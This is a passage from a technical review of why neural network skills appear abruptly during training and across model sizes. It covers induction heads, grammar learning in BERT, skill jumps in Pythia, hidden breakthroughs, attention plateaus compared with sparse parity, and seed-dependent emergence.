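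Induction heads formed at the same time. An induction head is an attention head that predicts that the current token will be followed by whatever followed it last time. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head can then find a token whose predecessor matches the current one, and copy it. The one-layer models had no earlier layer to supply this record, and they never went through the transition.

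Some predictions got worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because they now predicted "Dursley" there.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix in information from the preceding token, which removes the need for an earlier layer to do so. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. When they removed the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

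They did not repeat the removal test on their largest models, which they could examine at only 15 points in training. For those models, the main evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time. A third development, such as layers learning to work together, could have caused both.

Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change, but it is less abrupt than learning parity. The loss was already falling when the transition began, and it then fell faster for a short stretch, which appears as a bump in the loss curve. For large models, the transition covers only 1% to 2% of the whole run. But it starts at 2.5 billion tokens and ends at 5 billion, so it takes up half of all training up to that point, compared with 4% for the parity network. That is about as gradual as the wider jumps in Nam and colleagues' solvable model.

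In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a somewhat faster change when they trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, so the drop took up the last third of the training to that point. Panigrahi and colleagues saw a similar drop after an initial plateau when they trained BERT.

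Near the start of the drop, attention heads suddenly specialised in grammatical relations. One head might link nouns with their adjectives, and another verbs with their objects. For each type of relation, the researchers picked the best head and counted how often its strongest attention weight connected the right two words. This score jumped and then levelled off while the loss was still falling.

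The models' grammar improved abruptly a little later. Chen and colleagues measured it with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The jumps also appeared on continuous metrics.

The researchers tested whether grammatical ability depended on the attention patterns by adding a loss penalty for attention between grammatically related words. The jump in grammatical ability disappeared. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for normal models.

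Guessing would score 50%, so the penalised models had still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Their loss also dropped sharply, at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. A parity network has no alternative strategy, because only one set of positions predicts the label.

Other results make the role of these attention patterns less clear. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the patterns did not correlate with the models' abilities. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps than normal training, although this advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such abrupt changes might vanish with the right architecture and optimiser settings. Parity learning is similar, since two of Barak and colleagues' 15 configurations had no plateau.

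### Single skills in Pythia

Most skills are too narrow to change the average loss much. Olsson and colleagues point out that even learning arithmetic would barely affect it. Researchers therefore have to track such skills one at a time, as Baherwani and colleagues did for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters.

They used four tasks, each with a single prompt and one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. In-context repetition is similar but uses a word, so after "attention" has appeared once, the model has to complete "atten" with "tion". Pattern completion requires the next entry in a numbered list, a skill that Michaud and colleagues identified in Pythia. In the fourth task, indirect object identification, the prompt mentions John and Mary, and the model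 has to work out that John is giving something to Mary.

The researchers counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model ranked the correct token as most likely, and they confirmed that models did not lose a skill afterwards. Models of the same size acquired a given skill at very different times depending on the seed, and some small models never acquired it.

For each task, the researchers also plotted the probability of the correct token in one training run, and it rose sharply within a short interval. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post that accompanies the paper, describes the copying task in a 410-million-parameter model. The probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints.

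The timing also depends on what a network has already learned. In a separate experiment with 160-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues trained some networks on artificial sequences, such as strings of matching brackets, before training them on text. These networks acquired in-context repetition earlier than networks that had seen only text. The artificial sequences did not consistently help with pattern completion, and the researchers caution that they used only four seeds.

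### What changes at the jump

To find out what had changed inside a model, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the checkpoint just before it. They ran the same prompt through both. Then, using a form of activation patching, they replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one, left all the weights unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After testing every head separately, they patched the most effective ones together, up to 16 at a time.

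Patching these heads restored most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Many of their attention patterns were easy to interpret. In the copying task, one head had gone from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, while another had learned to attend to the number it needed to copy. In the task with John and Mary, one head in the earlier model gave a lot of weight to John, the wrong answer. In the later model, most of that weight had moved to Mary.

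The earlier model therefore already had much of what it needed to use the right tokens, but was not attending to them. This is where the Pythia results most closely resemble sparse parity, in which finding the hidden bits is hard but computing their parity is easy.

The experiment does not show how long the rest of the computation had been in place, because Baherwani and colleagues patched the new attention patterns only into the checkpoint immediately before the jump. If the patterns also worked in much earlier checkpoints, that would suggest that the other parts had developed long before the skill appeared. If they worked only in the last checkpoint or two before the jump, the other parts probably developed at about the same time as the attention patterns.

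It is also unclear how many heads a skill requires. According to the blog post, patching two heads recovers most of the gain on the copying task. The paper instead emphasises that the gain grows with the number of patched heads and that many heads contribute.

The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then used for the test, so some may help only with that prompt. Before choosing, they excluded heads that had only increased their attention to the first token from every position, a common pattern that is hard to interpret. That left roughly 120 to 270 candidates in each 410-million-parameter model.

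As a check, they repeated the selection with other copying prompts and compared the resulting sets of 16 heads. On average, two sets shared 6 of their 26 distinct heads. This overlap of about 23% is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it ranged from 7% to 46% between seeds. Different copying prompts seem to rely on partly the same mechanism.

### How sharp the Pythia jumps are

The copying jump is at least as fast as parity's by the measure used above. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, and its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for almost all of training. If "most of training" means more than half, a jump between neighbouring checkpoints takes less than 1.4% of the training up to that point.

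Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are also too widely spaced to time an early jump. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2 billion. A transition from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, like the one Olsson and colleagues found, would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. It would look like a vertical line on a graph of the whole run, even though it takes up half of the training up to that point. In-context repetition appeared early even in small models, so its curve cannot show whether the change was as abrupt as parity's or as gradual as the formation of induction heads.

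Baherwani and colleagues argue that the jumps do not come from the choice of metric, because they measure the probability of the correct token, which is continuous. But a probability can look flat near zero while its logarithm rises steadily, and they do not report the logarithm.

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that guesses uniformly at random gives each one a probability of 0.00002. Suppose the probability of the correct number was 0.05 at the last checkpoint before the copying jump, low enough to look close to zero on a graph. The jump to 0.6 would then have multiplied it by 12 in a single interval. The earlier rise from 0.00002 to 0.05 would have multiplied it by 2,500, but over more than 70 intervals, which is an average increase of at most about 12% per interval.

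On these assumptions, the logarithm rose more than 20 times as fast during the jump as it did on average before, so the curve would bend sharply on a logarithmic scale too. The bend doesn't show whether the logarithm was flat beforehand. An unnoticed earlier rise by a factor of 2,500 would be a useful warning to a forecaster, but the skill would look much more like parity if the logarithm had been flat.

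Using one prompt per task may also make the skills look more all-or-nothing than they are. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model solved different copying prompts at different times. All ten 410-million-parameter models eventually solved the original prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in the follow-up check. A score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them. The researchers suggest that a model may acquire the ability to copy all at once, but learn separately for each prompt when to use it.

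The tasks are also elementary, and the models have fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated skills in the same way.

### Jumps beneath a smooth loss

Tracking a chosen skill can only reveal jumps in skills that researchers have thought to test. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) searched for jumps without naming the skills beforehand. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss by example and by the direction in which training moves the weights.

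The method starts by finding directions in which the loss curves most strongly, meaning that its slope changes quickly as the weights move. For each example x and each direction b, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along b:

contribution of b ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement along b) + a correction for curvature.

For instance, if the slope is −2 and a training step moves the weights by 0.1 along b, the method attributes a drop in loss of about 0.2 to that direction. Adding up these contributions over training gives each example one curve per direction. The method then groups examples whose curves change at similar times, since they may depend on the same newly learned skill.

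Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as tens and hundreds, but not by whether they required carrying a one. In the best of these groups, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. The model had learned something specific about carrying that the ordinary loss curves did not show.

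They then trained a 40-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. They discarded directions that did not lower the average loss. Of the 26 left, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for some groups changed suddenly along a particular direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

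These results support the idea that a smooth loss can combine several separate changes, but they are weaker evidence that skills appear suddenly. Improvement along one direction can coincide with slow change, or even deterioration, along others. A model's performance depends on its total loss, which changed gradually for these tokens, so someone using the model would notice no jump.

Kangaslahti and colleagues' count of hidden breakthroughs is also weak evidence of sharpness. They find the point where each curve bends most, and count a group if this point comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. In the arithmetic experiment, 36% of the POLCA groups met this condition, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. But even a gently bending curve has a point where it bends most, so the count measures when changes happen, not how abrupt they are.

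The curves also exclude, for each direction, the tokens whose loss had risen along it, which on average were about half of the Wikipedia sample. The researchers note that each direction may mix several concepts. They also note that the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so applying it to large models may require a way of choosing directions that takes less computation.

Michaud and colleagues measured the ordinary loss on about 10 million individual tokens in much larger models. The largest Pythia model they tested had 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the weights that represent the vocabulary. They compared finished models of different sizes, so their results concern emergence across scale rather than abrupt learning, but they cover far more text than the four Pythia tasks.

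Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill, and polygenic if it depends on many. The loss on a monogenic token should drop once, when the model is large enough to learn the skill, while the loss on a polygenic token should fall in several smaller steps. They found examples of both patterns, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. In multitask sparse parity, by contrast, every example depends on one skill.

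The Pythia models' losses also did not fall into two groups, as they do for a network trained on multitask sparse parity, whose loss is near zero on the tasks it has learned and about one bit on the others. Losses near zero were by far the most common in the Pythia models, but tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss. The models gave these tokens a probability between about 0.1% and 3%.

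The absence of two groups does not rule out discrete skills. Many texts have several plausible continuations, so even a perfect model could not predict every token with certainty, and the lowest possible loss varies from token to token. This variation could blur the two groups into one continuous distribution even if the network learned every relevant skill in a jump.

The gradual curves are similarly ambiguous. Michaud and colleagues interpret them as the sum of several jumps, but a sum of enough small jumps can approximate almost any smooth curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the underlying learning as smooth. The sharp curves are also uncertain, because with only one training run per model size, an apparent jump on a single token could be noise.

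Under the many-skill interpretation, performance on a complex task would improve gradually if models learn the required skills at very different sizes, and suddenly if they learn them at nearly the same size. A sudden improvement would therefore not imply that the task is a single indivisible skill like parity.

The table compares these cases. The speed of the drop is the amount of training it takes, divided by the total amount of training completed when it ends.

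| Case | Flat loss beforehand | Speed of the drop | Dependence on seed | Share of behaviour affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Yes, at chance | About 4% in the simplified four-block network | Timing depends heavily on the initial weights | The whole task |
| Induction heads | No, the loss was already falling | About 50% | Similar window across many models | Enough text to bend the average loss |
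| Grammar in BERT | Yes, in a similar training run | About a third | Similar timing in three seeds | The average loss and many grammatical tests |
| Four tasks in Pythia | Probability near zero in the copying example, logarithm not reported | Under 1.4% in the copying example, unclear for early jumps | Timing varies widely, and some small models never succeed | One prompt per task |
| Most tokens in Pythia | Unknown within a run | Gradual improvement across model sizes | Unknown, with one run per size | Most of the tested text |

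## Whether a plateau needs a parity-like task

The loss on a task can stay flat for a long time and then fall fast, as it does on sparse parity, even when the task gives the partial signal that parity lacks. Plateaus are common in neural network training, and *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) lists examples from regression and formal language recognition. Some tasks with a plateau do resemble parity, while others offer a clear signal from the start that the network is slow to use.

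### A regression with one relevant token

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) designed a task of the second kind. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of the last token alone, W*x_T. Each number in the last token correlates with the output on its own, unlike the bits in a parity.

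The network is a stripped-down transformer. It takes a weighted average of the tokens, using its attention weights, and multiplies the result by a matrix W. It therefore has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds there. Two numbers describe its progress. The first, w, measures how far W has moved towards W*. It starts at 0 and should end at √d. The second, a, is the gap between the attention score of the last token and the score of any other. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which gives the last token a weight of

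α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) · e^(−a)).

At the start a = 0, so the last token gets 1/T of the attention, the same as every other token. If we leave out small terms for the noise from the other tokens, gradient descent with very small steps obeys

dw/dt = α · (√d − αw) / d  
da/dt = α · (1 − α) · w · (√d − αw) / d.

The second equation contains w as a factor, so attention cannot start to move while w is 0. Attending more to the relevant token does not help until the network can use it. The matrix can start learning at once, but it learns slowly because the relevant token makes up only 1/T of the average. Once w has grown a little, attention shifts towards the last token. This makes w grow faster, which in turn makes attention shift faster.

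Zucchet and colleagues approximated these equations near the starting point and calculated how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

t ≈ (√d · T / 2) · ln(2ε · √d · T).

The plateau's length is therefore of order √d · T, times a logarithm. The logarithm appears because the approximation treats attention as a linear function of a. Keeping the exponential when solving the equations removes the logarithm and gives a length of about 1.25 · √d · T for large T and d. This agrees with the simulations, in which the plateau grew as T^0.99 · d^0.49.

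The resulting curve looks very much like the parity curve. With 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, the attention on the last token has only doubled after about three quarters of the plateau, and the loss has fallen by about 0.1%. Most of the drop in loss then takes little more than 1% of the total time. The relevant weight in the four-block disjoint-PolyNet had also only doubled after three quarters of the time.

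This task does not require a plateau, since an ordinary linear regression with a separate matrix for each position learns from the same data without one. The regression's loss halves in about 22 units of training time, while the attention model needs more than 5,000 units to leave its plateau. The regression has to fit 512 matrices instead of one, but it does not have to learn an attention pattern first.

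The two kinds of plateau also lengthen at different rates. In this model, doubling the number of tokens doubles the length of the plateau. Learning parity takes roughly n^k computation, where n is the number of bits and k the number of hidden positions, so doubling the number of bits multiplies the computation by about 8 with three hidden positions and about 64 with six.

### How repetition shortens the wait

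Zucchet and colleagues modelled two forms of the repetition found in natural text. In the first, the relevant token appears B times in the same sequence, which gives it B times as much initial attention and shortens the plateau to order √d · T/B. The fitted exponent for B was −0.99, so ten appearances make the plateau about ten times shorter.

In the second form, one particular token takes the relevant place in a share p of the training sequences. The theory predicts a plateau proportional to

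√d · T / √(p² · d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64, a token that appears in the relevant position a quarter of the time roughly halves the plateau. The network first learns what to do with this token, which draws its attention to the right position and then helps it learn from all the other tokens. Biased strings help with parity in a similar way, so a plateau that shrinks when the data becomes more repetitive could come from either kind of task. The benefit is temporary, because the simplified network learns more slowly in the long run.

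Standard transformers trained on a version of this task also showed a plateau and a sharp drop, but the exponents changed. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the plateau's length scaled as d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80). With a single layer, the exponent for context length, T, was 1.07 under plain gradient descent and 0.57 under Adam. It fell further, from 0.58 to about 0.3, when the relevant token's position was fixed instead of random. The exponent for context length therefore depends on the training method and details of the task, not just on how many tokens matter.

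Zucchet and colleagues also tested their account on associative recall, a task that researchers often use to study in-context learning. The context is a list of paired symbols, such as A with X and Z with Y, followed by the first symbol of one pair. If that symbol is Z, the answer is Y. Transformers usually solve this task with an induction head, which needs two sparse attention patterns in different layers.

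A four-layer transformer learned the task abruptly, and both attention patterns formed at the same time. The number of steps before it reached 5% accuracy grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied the steps by almost five. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because each pattern has to wait for the other, but they have not tested this explanation.

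Repetition also sped up learning here. Repeating the relevant symbol within the context made learning up to four times as fast, and using some symbols more often across the training data made it up to twice as fast, even when the test data contained no repetition. With too much repetition, however, the transformer learned shortcuts. For example, if the relevant pair appears several times, the transformer can output the most frequent value, which fails when every pair appears once.

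How a plateau grows with context length is an unreliable way to identify a task. The exponent for associative recall is 2.25, close to the exponent of 2 for a three-bit parity, which takes a number of steps that grows as n² by Abbe and colleagues' rule. Someone who measured only the effect of context length could easily mistake associative recall for a three-bit parity.

### What a transformer outputs during the plateau

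Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. While its loss was flat, the network mostly repeated its outputs, except at the first position, which it had learned to copy. Repetition was rare before training, but within about 50 steps around 80% of outputs were the same as the next one.

The network's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes each output, had also become nearly identical in direction across positions, so the network was in effect treating different positions as the same. Excluding the first position, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists pointing the same way, reached about 0.95.

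Attention improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each sum. It rose gradually from nearly 0 to about 0.8 during training, and was already rising clearly between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed.

They then changed the attention during training to see whether it controlled how long the plateau lasted. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 made the network learn faster and kept the average similarity of its hidden states below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made both the plateau and the repetition last longer.

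In another test, a new network that started with a trained network's embeddings and attention weights learned the rest without a significant plateau. Starting instead with the trained layers that process each position separately did not remove the plateau. The plateau therefore came mainly from the time needed to learn the attention pattern, as in Zucchet and colleagues' model.

But the task is still like parity. The input numbers run from 1 to 16, so knowing one of two neighbours rules out only one of the 17 possible sums. Attending to just one of the right numbers is therefore almost useless, as it is for a parity of two bits. Slow attention and a lack of partial signal are compatible explanations here. Gopalani and Hu also trained transformers to copy or reverse a sequence, tasks in which each output depends on a single input. Those plateaus were very brief, as we would expect from both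 explanations for such short sequences.

The same symptoms appear in language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity of the last layer's hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. At that stage, the models often repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo 2, another open language model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and had dropped to 0.43 by step 600. These changes happen at the very beginning of training, so they cannot explain why a skill such as copying appears tens of thousands of steps later.

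A task can also resemble parity more than its description suggests. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a small BERT model to fill in missing entries in 7-by-7 matrices. The matrices had rank 2, which means every row is a combination of the same two rows. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then fell sharply. During the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and filled the missing ones with 0.

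Zero was a sensible answer. The matrices came from random numbers equally likely to be positive or negative, so one or two other entries give no information about the sign of a missing one. Predicting that sign takes at least three entries, those at the other corners of a rectangle that includes the missing entry. In a matrix of rank 1, the missing sign is the product of those three signs, which is a parity of three bits. With rank 2 the relation is looser, but a model still gains nothing by learning to use the entries one at a time.

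Gopalani and colleagues also found that better attention alone did not lower the model's error. They took the model from step 4,000, well before the drop, and replaced its attention weights with those from the end of training. Its error on the missing entries hardly changed, going from 0.2236 to 0.2246. In the Pythia patching test, later attention patterns did restore most of a skill, but the earlier checkpoint came immediately before the jump. At step 4,000, the rest of the matrix model had probably not yet learned to use the information the new attention weights supplied.

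### Telling the network where to look

Baherwani and colleagues compared two artificial tasks. The first was their set of 16 sparse parities, each over 3 of 16 input bits. The total loss of a one-layer transformer fell in separate drops, each as it learned one more output bit. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly to focusing on the right inputs for a single output. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

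The researchers then added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs. With this hint, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Even when each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, the network finished in fewer than 1,000 steps with the hint, whereas it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs. This fits the number of possible sets, since 16 bits contain 12,870 sets of 8 but only 560 sets of 3. When an output depends on every input, only one set is possible, and a transformer's initial attention, which is spread evenly, is already correct. With 32 inputs, the network almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them.

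These difficulties also depended on the network. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned but fixed way of combining positions, learned the parities about ten times as fast as a transformer. Adding layers to the transformer did not help, and versions with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps.

The second task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step according to a rule. Here the rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network saw 16 successive rows and had to predict the cells in order. Each sequence followed one of 256 rules, so the network also had to infer the rule from the earlier rows.

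The relevant cells are always the three nearest in the previous row, but they become harder to find as the rows get longer. Baherwani and colleagues measured the plateau as the number of steps until the loss fell below 1.3, compared with about 1.39 for guessing among the four colours. The plateau lengthened steadily as they increased the row from 4 to 256 cells, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention on the three correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

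They conclude that context length is the main cause of the plateau. Changing the number of rules or colours did not affect the plateau's length, except where the task became too hard to learn in the time allowed. But each batch contained a fixed number of tokens, so longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch and fewer examples of different rules. Adding rows also lengthened the context, but when there were very few rows, it shortened the plateau, probably because the extra rows helped the network identify the rule.

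The hint removed the plateau in both tasks, so we can't use it to determine which of them resembles parity. It shows that progress depended on the attention pattern, but not why the pattern took so long to form. For the parities, the hint reveals the hidden positions, and finding them is the whole difficulty. For the automata, it mainly removes the need to find a simple local pattern in a long sequence.

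### What would separate the causes

Plateaus also occur without attention. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied targets that correlate with individual inputs, which is exactly what a parity lacks. If r layers of a deep network start with weights of a small size ε, the signal has to pass through all of them and arrives greatly weakened. The length of the first plateau is then proportional to

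ln(1/ε) if r = 2, and ε^(−(r−2)) if r is 3 or more.

With ε = 0.01, three such layers multiply the wait by about 100 and four by about 10,000, up to constant factors. The reason is the same as in the disjoint-PolyNet, where k weights multiplied one another, except that the number of small layers replaces the number of hidden bits.

*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes another cause of plateaus, which Saad and Solla identified in small two-layer networks. At first, all the hidden neurons learn the same mixture of the features in the target. The loss stays flat until small differences between the neurons grow large enough for each to specialise.

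A learning curve that is flat and then steep is weak evidence that the task is parity-like. The absence of a plateau does not rule out such a task either, since two of Barak and colleagues' networks learned parity without one. The height of a plateau is more informative than its shape because it can show which partial solution the network has found.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) demonstrated this with a task in which each string has K possible answers and a short code selects the right one. The loss plateaued at ln K, the value for a network that gives the K candidates equal probability and ignores the code. The length of the plateau did not depend on K. With 10,000 training examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether there were 5 candidates or 36. It grew as the number of examples to the power 1.19. Most of these runs used a single seed, so the exponent is uncertain,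 but the experiment shows how to separate possible causes by varying one at a time.

The table applies the same idea to the main explanations of a long plateau.

| Case | Growth of the plateau | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, k hidden positions among n | About n^(k−1) steps | Doubling n: 4 times as long for k = 3, 32 times for k = 6 |
| One relevant token, simplified attention model | √d · T | Doubling T: twice as long |
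| One relevant token, two-layer transformer | d^1.29 · T^0.80 | Doubling T: 1.7 times as long |
| Associative recall | 2.25th power of the number of pairs | Doubling the pairs: 4.8 times as long |
| Rare skill with frequency p | About 1/p | Halving p: about twice as long |
| Deep network, r small layers (r ≥ 3) | ε^(−(r−2)) | Halving ε: twice as long for r = 3, 4 times for r = 4 |

Rarity is the easiest factor to allow for, because researchers can measure the plateau in examples of the skill instead of training steps. If making the skill rarer lengthens the plateau in steps but not in examples, rarity explains the extra steps. The plateau's length in examples then measures how hard the skill is to learn from the examples available.

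Researchers could next vary how many inputs the network must combine while keeping the context length fixed. By Abbe and colleagues' rule, each additional hidden bit in a parity multiplies the plateau's length by roughly the number of bits in the string, or about 100 for 100-bit strings. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, a target that summed contributions from several tokens would have a plateau no longer than a target that depended on one token, because each token would provide its own signal. Requiring the network to combine more inputs would therefore lengthen only parity's plateau, while a longer context would lengthen both.

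The comparison would have to use the same architecture, optimiser and initial weights, since all three affect the exponents. Baherwani and colleagues came close to this when they varied both the number of input bits and the number that mattered. But for those parities they reported the loss after a fixed amount of training instead of the length of the plateau, so their results show which versions are hard but do not give a scaling law. The test would be harder on natural text, where researchers would need several versions of one skill that differ only in how many pieces of information the model has to combine.

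## Whether jumps during training explain emergence across model sizes

A jump in a learning curve shows when one model acquired a skill. Emergence across scale depends on how the timing or probability of such a jump changes with model size.

### How size could matter

Small models may lack a skill only because they learn it more slowly than larger ones, so they are still on their plateaus when training ends and would have learned it with more training.

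Larger models may also have room for rarer skills. If each skill takes about four neurons, as Nam and colleagues estimated, their formula predicts that a network with ten neurons will learn the two most common skills fully, the third at half strength, and the fourth not at all, however long it trains.

Finally, a network may need a minimum size to represent the skill. A two-layer ReLU network needs at least k neurons to compute a parity of k bits. This minimum depends on the architecture, since one neuron with a wave-like activation function is enough.

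Researchers can test these explanations by training a small model for longer or giving it more examples of the skill. If neither helps, the model is probably too small. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on an emergent task made the skill appear in smaller models. Those models probably had enough capacity but had seen too few examples.

### From learning times to success rates

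Let t_N be the step at which a model of size N acquires the skill. It varies from seed to seed. If training lasts T steps and models never lose the skill once they have it, then

chance that a finished model has the skill = P(t_N ≤ T).

Suppose the median learning time falls with size as N^(−γ), and the logarithm of the learning time is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance of success is then

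P(t_N ≤ T) = Φ(γ · ln(N/N₀) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N₀ is the size at which half the runs succeed. The chance rises from 10% to 90% as ln N increases by 2.56 · σ/γ. If γ = 0.5, a model four times as large learns twice as fast. If σ is also 0.5, a run one standard deviation slower than the median takes 1.65 times as long. The rise from 10% to 90% then requires a 13-fold increase in size.

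This formula does not include the length of each jump, so the success rate would rise gradually with size even if every model learned the skill in a single step. The length of the jump affects how many models finish training partway through it. When jumps are short compared with the differences in timing between seeds, almost every finished model either has the skill or lacks it, so the scores are bimodal, falling into two separate groups.

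Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 for a small model, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.9 for a large one. The average over many seeds rises in a straight line across the three sizes. A researcher who trains only one model of each size will see one of the following results.

| Small | Medium | Large | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 25% |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 38% |
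| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 16% |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 3% |
| Some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeds | | | 18% |

The first two rows look like emergence at a definite size, and together they occur 63% of the time. If two teams repeat the experiment independently, there is a 19% chance that both find such a threshold but at different sizes. Using the same seed for every size does not solve this because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the initial weights it produces for different sizes are not meaningfully related.

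### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured these success rates directly. At each size, they trained small transformers from 250 seeds on counting and from 200 seeds on addition, then tested whether the networks could apply the rule to longer problems than they had seen. In the counting task, the transformer receives two numbers and has to list every number from the first to the second. It trained on problems of length up to 30 and was tested at length 60. For addition, it trained on lengths up to 35 digits and was tested at 40 digits.

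On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, but the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On counting, the curve connecting single runs of different model sizes was abrupt for some seeds and nearly straight for others.

No addition run succeeded at the smallest sizes. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Both are well below the sizes at which success became the most common result. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity needed for the skill, which a researcher who did only one run per size would usually overestimate.

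The exact minimum number of layers is uncertain. An appendix lists two-layer addition models among those with the most clearly bimodal results, which conflicts with a minimum of three. Also, even if all 200 runs fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so the failures would not prove that success is impossible.

These failures differ from that of a parity network still on its plateau, because Zhao and colleagues trained every model until it had converged on the training problems. One-layer counting models, for example, were almost perfect at length 30 but always failed at length 60, however wide they were. The failed runs had found a solution that worked only for shorter problems, so longer training might not have helped. Size seems to have changed which solution the networks found.

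A larger model was not always more likely to succeed. When the researchers widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell, because fewer runs succeeded, and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs, those above 50%, improved throughout.

The researchers also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each test problem, they measured the highest loss on any token, which varies continuously with the model's probabilities. The addition results remained bimodal, but the failures on counting were more spread out.

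Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitializations for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

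| Model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | About 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | About 25% or more in all runs |

Guessing among the four options scores 25%. A score near zero means the model did not produce a valid answer, so the two groups mainly reflect whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format. The groups also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, a test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001. But the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a model's overall loss may not show whether it was lucky with a particular skill.

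This is good evidence that chance can determine whether a language model acquires a skill, but weaker evidence about the effect of size. The comparison included only two sizes, and the larger model trained for five passes through the data while the smaller one trained for two. The extra training could explain some of the larger model's greater reliability. Each model also kept most of its pretrained weights, and relearning a format may differ from learning it for the first time.

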